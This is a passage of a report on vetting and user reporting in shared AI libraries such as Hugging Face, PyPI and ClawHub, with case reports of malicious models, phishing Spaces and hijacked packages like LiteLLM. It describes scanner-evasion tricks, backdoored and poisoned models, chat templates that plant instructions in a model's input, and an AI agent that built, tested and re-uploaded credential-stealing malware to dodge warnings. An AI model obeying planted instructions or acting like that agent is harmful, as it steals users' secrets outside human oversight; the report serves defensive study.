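# Security of community-contributed AI components: vetting submissions and user reporting in shared model libraries

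## How shared AI libraries work and where checks happen

A shared AI library is a public website where people upload parts of AI systems for others to download and run. The parts include trained models, datasets, software packages that run models, and instruction files that add new abilities to AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands). Almost anyone can open an account and publish. People usually run the parts they download with their own access to files, passwords and networks, so one harmful upload can do damage on every machine that installs it.

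Administrators deal with harmful uploads through proactive vetting and user reports. In proactive vetting, the library checks a submission at or soon after upload, before anyone complains. In a user report, a user or outside researcher tells the library that a published item is harmful. Most libraries use both, but in very different proportions.

### Three kinds of library

A model hub holds trained models and datasets. The best known belongs to the company Hugging Face, which also accepts "Spaces", small web applications that demonstrate a model. Each upload is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps its full history of changes. In July 2026, a Hugging Face page listed over two million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. These figures are rounded and not carefully maintained, as the same page later gives the number of datasets as 500,000.

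Package registries are older. PyPI, the index for the Python programming language, accepts installable software of any kind, including most of the tools for training and loading models. Its home page showed 928,990 projects and about 22.5 million files in October 2026. For the previous year, PyPI (2025) reported 130,000 new projects and more than 3.9 million new files, or nearly 11,000 files a day. npm, the equivalent for JavaScript, calls itself the world's largest software registry but doesn't give a count. Libraries.io listed 5,245,097 packages there in about September 2025 (*npm*).

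The newest kind is the skill registry. ClawHub accepts skills and plugins for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* defines a skill as a bundle of text built around one file, `SKILL.md`, with optional scripts, templates and examples. The agent reads the text and follows it. The only figures for ClawHub's size, more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads, come from a May 2026 Product Hunt listing, *ClawHub*. They are a rough guide at best because it is unclear who wrote the listing.

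Models, packages and skills need different checks because they contain different things. A model should be little more than numbers, so a program found inside one is worth investigating. A package consists of programs, so a scanner has to determine what they are for. In a skill, the dangerous part may be a sentence in plain English.

### From account to removal

Anyone who wants to publish something harmful first needs an account. PyPI now checks the reputation of the e-mail address and rejects disposable ones. ClawHub, according to Product Hunt, requires an account of a minimum age on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. These rules slow down someone who opens many accounts but don't stop someone who has stolen an established one, so libraries rely on stronger logins to prevent theft. PyPI reported that by the end of 2025, more than 52% of its active users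 had a second login factor that a fake website cannot capture.

At upload, PyPI checks the name of each new project and flags likely typosquatting, which means publishing under a name that resembles a trusted one. It has also hardened its upload process against a class of malicious ZIP archives. Publishers can add their own evidence. More than a fifth of uploads in 2025 used PyPI's "trusted publishing," in which an automated build service proves its identity for each release, so the project no longer keeps a long-lived password that a thief could copy. Attestations, which are claims about a file that anyone can verify, accompanied 17% of uploads.

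Automatic scanning follows, but the order of events differs between libraries. Hugging Face starts a scan at each commit (a saved change to a repository), and its *Malware Scanning* warns that this can take a few minutes. Until the scan finishes, the file has no badge. Hugging Face doesn't mention holding the file during that time, so users may well download it before the scan is complete. ClawHub marks a release as "Pending" while its audit is running. A finished audit gets one of four main labels, which OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains: "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious".

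Labels appear on the listing, the public page for the item. Many developers never see them because they fetch models by name from inside a program. In 2024 the security company Protect AI pointed out that someone who loaded a Hugging Face model this way received no warning.

The next check can happen at download, and the user's employer often runs it. A company can route all downloads through a proxy, an intermediary server that refuses risky items. JFrog, which sells package management software, offers a proxy that blocks models it rates as high-risk. A cheaper measure is a dependency cooldown, an installer setting that refuses releases younger than a set number of days so that other people have time to find problems. The last opportunity for a check is when the user's own software loads the file.

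If a harmful item passes these checks, someone has to notice and report it. On Hugging Face, a user opens the repository's menu and picks a reason for the report. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the choices as ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other, with no option for malware. The report opens a public discussion, which the uploader can also read. According to Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub*, community members close some of these discussions themselves. ClawHub's form is better suited to reporting security problems. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* includes malicious listings, suspicious install instructions and impersonation among the valid reasons for a report.

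Administrators who take a report seriously can quarantine the item, a reversible step that prevents anyone from installing it while they examine it. OpenClaw may hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing. The owner can still see the diagnostics, and staff can lift a hold if the alarm was false. Removal is the final step. Hugging Face's Content Policy, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks online platforms' terms, treats malicious code as restricted content "subject to immediate action". The company can also suspend the account, and the uploader can complain by e-mail.

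A malicious item's exposure time is the time from its upload to its removal or quarantine. Removal stops new downloads but does not delete copies that people have already installed.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To share a model, a developer saves its weights to a file, which other people download and load into memory. Developers using PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, have usually saved these files with pickle, a format that comes with Python.

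A pickle file is a list of instructions. The loader reads the list from top to bottom and obeys each line. Most lines are dull: put this number on a pile, put this text on the pile, combine the last two items. But one kind of instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls that function with whatever lies on top of the pile. The format has them for a good reason, since rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it. Nothing in the format limits the calls to functions of that sort. In plain words, a harmless example might run:

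1. Fetch the function `print`.
2. Put the text "hello from inside the file" on the pile.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Throw away whatever the function returned.
5. Put the model's weights on the pile.
6. Stop, and hand over what is on the pile.

A user who loads this file sees a greeting on the screen and gets a working model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the same thing with a file that prints a message and then returns the saved data intact. An attacker would use a harmful function instead of `print`, and nothing would appear on the screen. The file can only call functions that are already on the machine, but this offers little protection because some of Python's built-in functions can run text as a program.

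A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them, list every function the file would fetch, and decide which are dangerous. Some scanners use a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. The security firm Trail of Bits argued in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a denylist can never be complete, since it would have to cover every risky function in practically every Python library. The firm built its scanner around an allowlist, a list of the only functions it permits. Hugging Face had already raised the same idea in its documentation. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also refused by default anything outside a short list of approved functions.

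Other developers have replaced the format with safetensors. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions for the loader to execute. An engineer at Hugging Face developed the format, and the company and two other AI organisations had Trail of Bits audit it.

GGUF, the common format for language models that people run on their own computers, also stores weights as plain numbers. But its header can hold other data, including the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text. A well-designed application restricts the template to handling text, so it cannot open files or send anything over the network. The template still runs on each turn of a conversation, so someone who alters it can add words to the model's input without changing any weights.

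A safe format also does not protect a user who tells the loader to run other files in the same repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models, does not yet support some model designs, so their publishers supply the missing Python code with the weights. The option `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default, allows Transformers to download that code and run it with the user's own permissions. With the option on, code from a repository whose weights are all in safetensors can do anything a malicious pickle can, and the publisher can later change what code runs unless the user has fixed the exact version to download.

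### Five groups of threat

Most scanners look for code that runs on loading. Pickle is the standard case, but other formats are open to the same abuse. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog gives the example of the Lambda layer in Keras, another framework, which lets a saved model carry a Python function. Packages pose the same threat, because installing or importing one normally runs some of its code.

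In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters a dataset or a model's weights so that the model behaves badly. If the bad behaviour appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, it is called a backdoor. The poisoned model is still a valid safetensors file, and an antivirus program won't detect the attack because poisoned data and weights contain no code.

Hidden instructions appear in text that a model or an agent will follow, such as a chat template or a skill. VirusTotal (2026), a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, described a ClawHub skill of this type. Its `SKILL.md` contained instructions for Windows users to open a password-protected archive hosted on an outside GitHub account and run the program inside. Several antivirus vendors detected that program as malicious, but the skill itself was only a text file containing the instructions.

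Impersonators rely on users being in a hurry. They pick an account or project name one letter away from a familiar one, or copy a well-known model's description. They can also fake the author's name on a change, because Git, the version-control software underneath Hugging Face's repositories, lets people enter any name and email address. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) offers cryptographic signatures as a remedy. A signed change gets a "Verified" mark if its signature matches a key in the author's profile. The signature proves who sent the file, but not that the file is safe.

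When an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account, checks on new accounts or odd names find nothing wrong, because the name is real, the account has a long history, and thousands of people already install its releases. PyPI's review of 2025 lists a widespread phishing attack on its users and a campaign that stole upload credentials through automated build scripts on GitHub. PyPI also looks periodically for expired domains, because a stranger can buy a domain that a maintainer has let lapse, receive the maintainer's e-mail and reset the password.

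The groups overlap because impersonation and takeover are ways of getting people to install something that usually belongs to one of the other three groups.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face has documented or announced six automatic checks on what people upload.

| Check | What it examines | What happens on a find |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan (ClamAV) | Every file, at each commit | Badge on the file, warning on the repository |
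| Pickle scan (picklescan) | Functions that a pickle file would fetch | List beside the file, suspicious entries highlighted |
| Secrets scan (TruffleHog) | Passwords, tokens and keys left in files | E-mail to the owner |
| Protect AI (Guardian) | Pickle, Keras and other model files in public repositories | Report on the hub |
| JFrog | Code found inside model files | Report on the hub |
| VirusTotal | The file's fingerprint, compared with earlier analyses | Status on the file's page |

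All six end in a label or a message, and Hugging Face documents no automatic block on publication or download for any of them. After a malware finding, the company advises the owner to remove the file. That advice makes sense for an innocent developer with an infected laptop but is useless if the owner is the attacker. Hugging Face users who want a block have to get it elsewhere, for instance from a proxy like JFrog's. On ClawHub, by contrast, OpenClaw e-mails publishers about versions it has blocked after a scanner found them malicious.

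ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program that compares files with the signatures of known malware. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has added detection of dangerous code in common model files, so the statement on Hugging Face's pickle page that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits is out of date. Hugging Face keeps the lists of safe and unsafe functions for its own pickle scan on a best-effort basis, calls the scan "not 100% foolproof", and leaves the final judgement to the user.

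The secrets scan mainly protects the publisher. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that TruffleHog tests each credential it finds with its service, and that the owner is emailed only about those that work. Owners can turn these emails off. Downloaders benefit indirectly, because using a working key left in a public file is one of the easier ways to take over an account.

According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, uses findings from a community of researchers who are paid bounties for reporting flaws, so that a report about one file leads to automatic checks of the others. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. Code inside a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by parsing the code it finds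 to see what it would do.

*Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) announced that VirusTotal was continuously scanning all 2.2 million public repositories, but the procedure it describes is only a lookup, so the partnership is easy to overrate. Hugging Face computes a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and checks whether VirusTotal has a record of it. No file contents leave the hub. This catches known malware that someone has uploaded again, but not a new malicious file, which has no record to retrieve. VirusTotal (2025) mentioned data poisoning and hidden backdoors in its own announcement, but a hash lookup cannot detect those in a new set of weights.

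Two measures describe how much trust a label deserves. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Both depend on what counts as a flag, which differs between companies. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that a "Dangerous" label on Hugging Face is not the same as a malicious finding by JFrog's product, and that either can flag a model the other passes.

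## Case reports of malicious uploads and how each was found

Security researchers have described several malicious uploads to Hugging Face in enough detail to follow them from publication to removal. The hub's own scanners clearly flagged the file in only one of the cases below before an outsider reported it, and people could still download that file afterwards.

### The nullifAI models

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models, `glockr1/ballr7` and another whose name was mostly zeros. The uploader had not tried to win users' trust by copying a well-known model or borrowing its name. The company's researchers thought the models looked less like a live attack than a trial of a new technique, which they named nullifAI.

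Both repositories contained PyTorch files with Python code at the start of the pickle. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands remotely.

Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Picklescan, did not mark either model as unsafe. PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but the uploader had compressed these with 7z, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan missed the malicious code. Using 7z also made the attack much weaker, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files. Someone who tried to load one of the models in the usual way would probably have seen an error message and come to no harm.

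The researchers then noticed that the pickle data itself broke off shortly after the malicious code, and they tested whether this alone could prevent the scanner from detecting it. They made a harmless pickle file that writes a line of text to disk, and Picklescan correctly warned about it. After they added one stray byte near the end, Picklescan stopped with an error at the damaged spot and listed no dangerous function. When they loaded the damaged file, Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text to disk.

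Picklescan and Python's loader gave different results because Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, while the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it. Malicious code at the top of the file therefore runs even if the rest is broken.

ReversingLabs found the models with its commercial scanner, which has rules for pickle files that run code, start new processes or open network connections. The company reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* confirms that Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to catch threats in broken files. ReversingLabs doesn't give the upload dates, so we can't tell how long the models were available in total. The case is good evidence that Picklescan missed threats in broken files, but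 it provides little evidence that users were harmed.

### Two pickle uploads in the spring of 2026

A cruder upload got through a year later. The repository `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` was described as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models. It contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. Real language models of this kind take up at least hundreds of megabytes, so comparing the file's size with its description would have raised suspicion.

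According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), researchers found the file on 30 March, after it had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. Each of the hub's scanners had either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Files usually wait only a few minutes, so a queue that lasts for days is a separate problem from a scanner missing malware. Hugging Face removed the model after the researchers reported it.

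Scanners did better in May. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) described `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, whose name suggested LoRA weights, a small set of adjustments that a user adds to a larger model. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, the files ran shell commands, inspected the machine, read sensitive files, collected environment variables (settings where programs often store passwords) and contacted outside servers.

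Hugging Face had already flagged this repository as unsafe, but nobody had acted on the flag. Ali found the repository during an automated scan of recent uploads and reported it on 5 May, when anyone could still download it. Without an automatic block, flagged repositories can be expected to stay available until a person steps in.

### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks an account called Open-OSS had published a repository with the same name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's model card, the page that introduces a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script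 from it.

The repository also looked popular. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, considers these figures almost certainly inflated. It checked the usernames of the accounts behind the likes and found that 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern, which is strong evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer has no similar breakdown for the downloads, so nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many were made by people.

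When users started the script, dummy code displayed what looked like a model in training. Meanwhile, a function whose name suggested a routine file check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to several more downloads and finally installed an infostealer, a program that sends saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message.

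The attack relied on a script that the user started by hand, so it didn't need pickle or any other weakness in a model format. The infostealer was never in the repository, so a scan there could at best have found the small program that fetched it. The attacker could change what victims received by editing the text on the other site.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May and published a first warning that afternoon, while the repository was still trending. Hugging Face's security team confirmed that the repository broke the terms of service and removed it. The download figures suggest that it was up for about a day. Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News (2026) reports how Hugging Face's scanners classified the files.

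Some of the accounts that liked Open-OSS/privacy-filter also followed an account called anthfu, where HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script. Their names mentioned Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular models, and all six dated from 24 April, 13 days before the discovery. HiddenLayer found them only by tracing the fake likes, so pushing Open-OSS/privacy-filter to the top of the trending list may well have led to the discovery of the other six.

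The campaign may extend beyond Hugging Face. A domain that supplied the infostealer had also supplied another malicious program, which contacted a server already known from an attack through npm. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". The shared server doesn't support a stronger claim, because different criminals can use the same one.

### Mir2k and timdedid

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November 2026. Many users regard GGUF files as safe because loading one runs no Python code.

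Most of the models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning someone had removed the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. The big AI companies don't usually publish such versions, so people who want one get used to downloading from strangers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) also reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon. Presumably whoever ran the account wanted the repositories in place before users searched for those models.

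Mir2k's attack had two parts. The first was a Windows program hidden at the end of each model file. The header of a GGUF file specifies where the model's data is, and software that runs the model ignores anything after that data. In one file, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler at the end, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

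At this stage the hidden program could not start. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the chat templates in both files. The new template told the model to open every answer with a line of code for the user to run. Pasting that line into a Windows command window would unpack and start the hidden program. According to ThreatRoundup, the program could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

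The timdedid models carried the attack in their template rather than in a hidden program. The template checked the user's message for the phrase "What is" and, when it appeared, inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download a script and run it. This affects only people who have connected the model to an agent with permission to run commands. Because the phrase is so common, they would soon have triggered the attack. Düzgün did not recover what the script would have installed next.

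Both methods depend on something people do after loading the model, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims. The title of Düzgün's report gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November and never updated it had the hidden program without the template that would start it. An infection from those copies is much less likely, but they are still unsafe to keep.

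According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Pickle scanners have nothing to check in a GGUF file. But the extra data was there from the first upload, and a scanner can find it without any knowledge of malware if it calculates from the header where the model should end and reports anything beyond that point. The safetensors loader already rejects files with this kind of extra data, but this check doesn't protect against the altered template, which safetensors models keep in a separate file.

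The templates should not have been a surprise either. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025, 16 months earlier. The combination and, above all, the delay were new. A reviewer who read the template on the day of upload would have found it clean, and a user who had checked the model carefully and later accepted an update would have received the attack. Pinning the download to an exact version protects against this, provided that the user also reviews any new version before switching to it.

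Düzgün found all five models in a scan of the hub's 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November, the day Mir2k activated its files. Sources disagree on how long the models had been up by then. Düzgün writes that the template came "days later" than the files. ThreatRoundup dates Mir2k's repositories to 22 November, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 22 and 24 November for the two uploads. But *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a HeadTopics repost of an article from the Japanese site GIGAZINE, gives 14 and 16 November.

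Accounts of the removal differ too. All five models were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Faisal described them as disabled the next day, while 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says they were removed on 29 November after a report to Hugging Face. 黃 also gives a final count of 2,807 downloads. If that count is right, people or automated programs downloaded the models another 379 times after the warning was public. Based on the earliest and latest dates, the first Mir2k model was online for between six and 15 days, and active for two or three of them.

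KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but found one of the timdedid models on Ollama, a separate library for models that people run at home. The file's fingerprint matched the malicious one, and the page showed 173 downloads. Hugging Face cannot remove copies from another library, and none of these accounts mentions an arrangement for passing on a warning.

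### An account run by an AI agent

In the same week, JFrog reported an account that an AI agent appeared to be running. The agent belonged to ARTEX, a program that turns a goal typed in plain language into hacking steps and carries them out with little further help. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), which quotes an FBI advisory, says that a Chinese engineer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse. By then other users had copied the project more than 12,000 times.

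ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which borrowed the name of a familiar model from Meta. The files contained a program for stealing credentials and no usable weights. The agent had prepared several ways to start it:

- Python files that would run if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`
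- two malicious pickle files
- a chat template that tried to break out of its restrictions

The default settings of current PyTorch and Transformers stop all three, so the attack needed either an old installation or a user who had changed a setting.

The program collected passwords and access keys from the machine and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A company that watches for connections to suspicious servers would have seen only traffic to a site its developers use every day.

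Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran for the first time, in a test on the agent's own machine. It sent the agent's secrets to the public repository, including its OpenAI key, database password and task list. These showed JFrog that the agent ran on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware itself. Most claims that an AI wrote a piece of malware rest on the style of the code, but this one rests on data from the agent's own machine. JFrog could not identify the person who gave the agent its goal.

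The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a piece of model-loading software would handle them. Five hours after the first upload, it published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, under a new account name. It had no weights and no pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face gave no warning. The model checked for folders and settings that suggest a particular type of server for running models.

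The new name may have been used before. A model with the same account name and title, *akashdutta1030/mistral-7b-utterance* (2026), is listed with a date of 4 March on featherless.ai, a site that runs Hugging Face models for its users. If the earlier model was genuine and its owner had given up the name, software that still requested it by name would have received the malicious files. ThreatRoundup doesn't mention this in its report of JFrog's findings, and the match could have another explanation.

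Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day they appeared. The two repositories meant to receive stolen data were empty, so JFrog knows of no victim. The agent's speed is more worrying than the result, because in one afternoon it went from a failed first attempt to an upload that drew no warning. A hub that takes days to respond to a report would meanwhile face many such attempts.

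### Harmful pages that lasted for a day or a year

In October 2026 the company Aikido Security found 42 Hugging Face Spaces that imitated the login pages of Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and other brands to steal passwords. Its malware scanner had flagged a single file with a fake login screen, and the company then searched for more with the help of an AI agent.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 23 of the 42 pages were more than a year old, 16 were between six and 12 months old, and three were from the previous three months. The oldest dated from April 2025. Aikido notified Hugging Face on 16 October, the day of the discovery, and all the pages were inaccessible by 29 October. The article cautions that a page's age does not show how long it caught victims. An attacker may send out links to a page for one week and then forget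 about it.

At the end of November, JFrog found that 175 accounts had published at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces on a single day, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages advertised cheats for the game Roblox and sent visitors through GitHub to a fake download site, where they were told to paste in a command that installed an infostealer. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. JFrog thinks the attackers expected to lose their pages within a couple of days and had the next batch ready.

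Most of the 175 accounts dated from the previous year. A minimum account age, like ClawHub's, does little against someone who registers accounts in advance and waits.

### Who noticed, and who gets to publish

In all of these cases, a researcher looking for malware, usually with an automated scanner, reported the upload. No account credits an ordinary user, which is surprising for a repository at the top of the trending list, even if most of its downloads were fake.

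Case reports overrepresent scanner failures and can omit malicious uploads that users caught, so they don't show that the hub's scanners rarely work or that users never notice anything. If a user complains about a model and Hugging Face deletes it, the only trace may be a discussion thread that disappears with the repository. If a scanner's warning keeps everyone away from a file, there is no incident to describe. ReversingLabs, HiddenLayer and JFrog all sell security products, and a file that their tools caught and Hugging Face's missed is better advertising than one that both caught. Nobody can work out the size of this bias from the reports alone.

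The exposure times in the table probably understate how long malicious uploads stay online, because the table includes only uploads that were detected. Aikido's pages show that harmful content can stay up for 18 months before anyone looks for it, and there may be older uploads of other kinds that no one has searched for yet.

JFrog, which found the ARTEX account and the game-cheat pages, is only loosely an "outside researcher" because it also supplies one of the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploads.

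| Case | Result from the hub's scanners | Detected by | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI, January 2025 | Not marked unsafe | Outside researcher (ReversingLabs) | Unknown before the report, under 24 hours after it |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | "No issue" or still in the queue | Outside researcher | Three days when found |
| `test-lora-weights`, May 2026 | Flagged as unsafe | Hub scanner, then outside researcher (Ali) | Still up when reported |
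| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | None reported | Outside researcher (HiddenLayer) | About a day |
| Phishing Spaces, October 2026 | None reported | Outside researcher (Aikido) | Up to about 18 months |
| Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026 | No alert on the Mir2k files | Outside researcher (Düzgün) | Six to 15 days for the first Mir2k model |
| ARTEX account, November 2026 | No warning on the second model | Outside researcher (JFrog) | Less than a day |
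| Game-cheat Spaces, November 2026 | None reported | Outside researcher (JFrog) | Probably a few days |

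## Case reports of attacks on established AI packages and on the hubs themselves

Most of the uploaders described so far had to persuade people to download something new, and Open-OSS apparently needed hundreds of fake likes to do it. An attacker who takes over a package that people already use doesn't have to persuade anyone, because installers and build systems fetch its next release automatically.

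Checks on names and new accounts find nothing wrong, and the download figures are real. Many people who receive the release have never heard of the package, because they installed another program that depends on it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026 describes malware added to established packages as "injected", in contrast to the new packages that make up most of the malware on the registry. Injected malware can spread by stealing publishing credentials from the developers who install it, which the attackers then use to tamper with more packages.

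### LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application switch between language models from different companies. It was an especially attractive target for thieves looking for keys to paid AI services, because it often has access to several of them and had 15 to 20 million installs a week in early 2026.

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua that checks software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automated build. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025. Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. For a few days, the attackers could have used an old token that still worked to read the new credentials.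 They compromised Trivy on 19 March.

LiteLLM's build referred to Trivy by a label that Trivy's publisher could move to different code, so the build pulled in the tampered version. This exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token, a stored key that lets anyone who has it publish releases. Telnyx, a telecoms company whose Python package connects programs to its services, had its token exposed the same way.

On 24 March the attackers used the first token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, soon after, 1.82.8. The new versions collected credentials and files from the user's machine and sent them to a remote server. In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a warning to a security mailing list, Schaumann (2026) adds that the code installed a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way back into the computer. A developer who inspected LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM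 Dependency Supply Chain*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, uses the case to warn about packages that don't match their source.

Unlike in any of the Hugging Face cases, an ordinary user raised the alarm. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, loaded the malicious version, which badly disrupted his computer. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, linked to McMahon's minute-by-minute account of his response. With help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated environment and found a file that started hidden code. Claude also suggested the address for reporting it. McMahon might not have investigated if the malware had run without noticeable effects.

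PyPI received 13 user reports through its "Report project as malware" feature. The first came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and administrators quarantined the release 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI gives the total exposure time as 2 hours 32 minutes, with the extra minute presumably due to rounding.

For Telnyx, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine 1 hour 57 minutes later, a total of 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI's software quarantined the package automatically after trusted reporters, whose reports carry extra weight, flagged it. This automatic response was the slower of the two. The software can act only once it has enough reports, and those depend on people finding the malware. Two cases are too few to say which method is usually faster.

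The quarantine and removal left some users confused. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, someone who had heard about version 1.82.8 looked for it on PyPI, saw only 1.82.6, and asked whether PyPI had rolled back the change. They still needed to check their own machine for 1.82.8, which the project page no longer showed.

### How many installs received the malware

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions over 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM's 15 to 20 million installs a week average 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, and PyPI uses a figure of about 1,700. The malicious versions were therefore downloaded at about 46% of the package's average install rate.

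PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs did not pin a version, so the installer took the newest one. The calculation is sound as a rough estimate, but it compares installs on a Tuesday, in the late morning in Europe, with an average that includes nights and weekends. If LiteLLM normally gets more installs than average at that hour, the true share was lower.

The share also counts installs, not people. A build server that reinstalls its software 50 times a day can add 50 downloads, and so can a mirror, which is a server that automatically copies the registry.

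If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 took place before anyone had reported the malware, and about 57,000 while PyPI was dealing with the reports. An instant quarantine after the first report would therefore have prevented slightly less than half of the downloads. Preventing the rest requires earlier detection, or users who wait before installing new releases.

PyPI's figure for the exposure time is better than LiteLLM's, which is much shorter. According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. But 119,000 downloads in that time would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM together. PyPI also keeps the records of uploads and quarantines.

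Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These figures approximate the number of victims better than download counts do, though a company's domain could also appear in the archive because someone outside the company had their password for its service stolen.

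### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March from a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists further measures:

- releases from a private repository through Trusted Publishers
- signed container images (ready-made copies of the software with everything it needs to run)
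- a rule that only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish

On 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, in the words of LiteLLM (2026).

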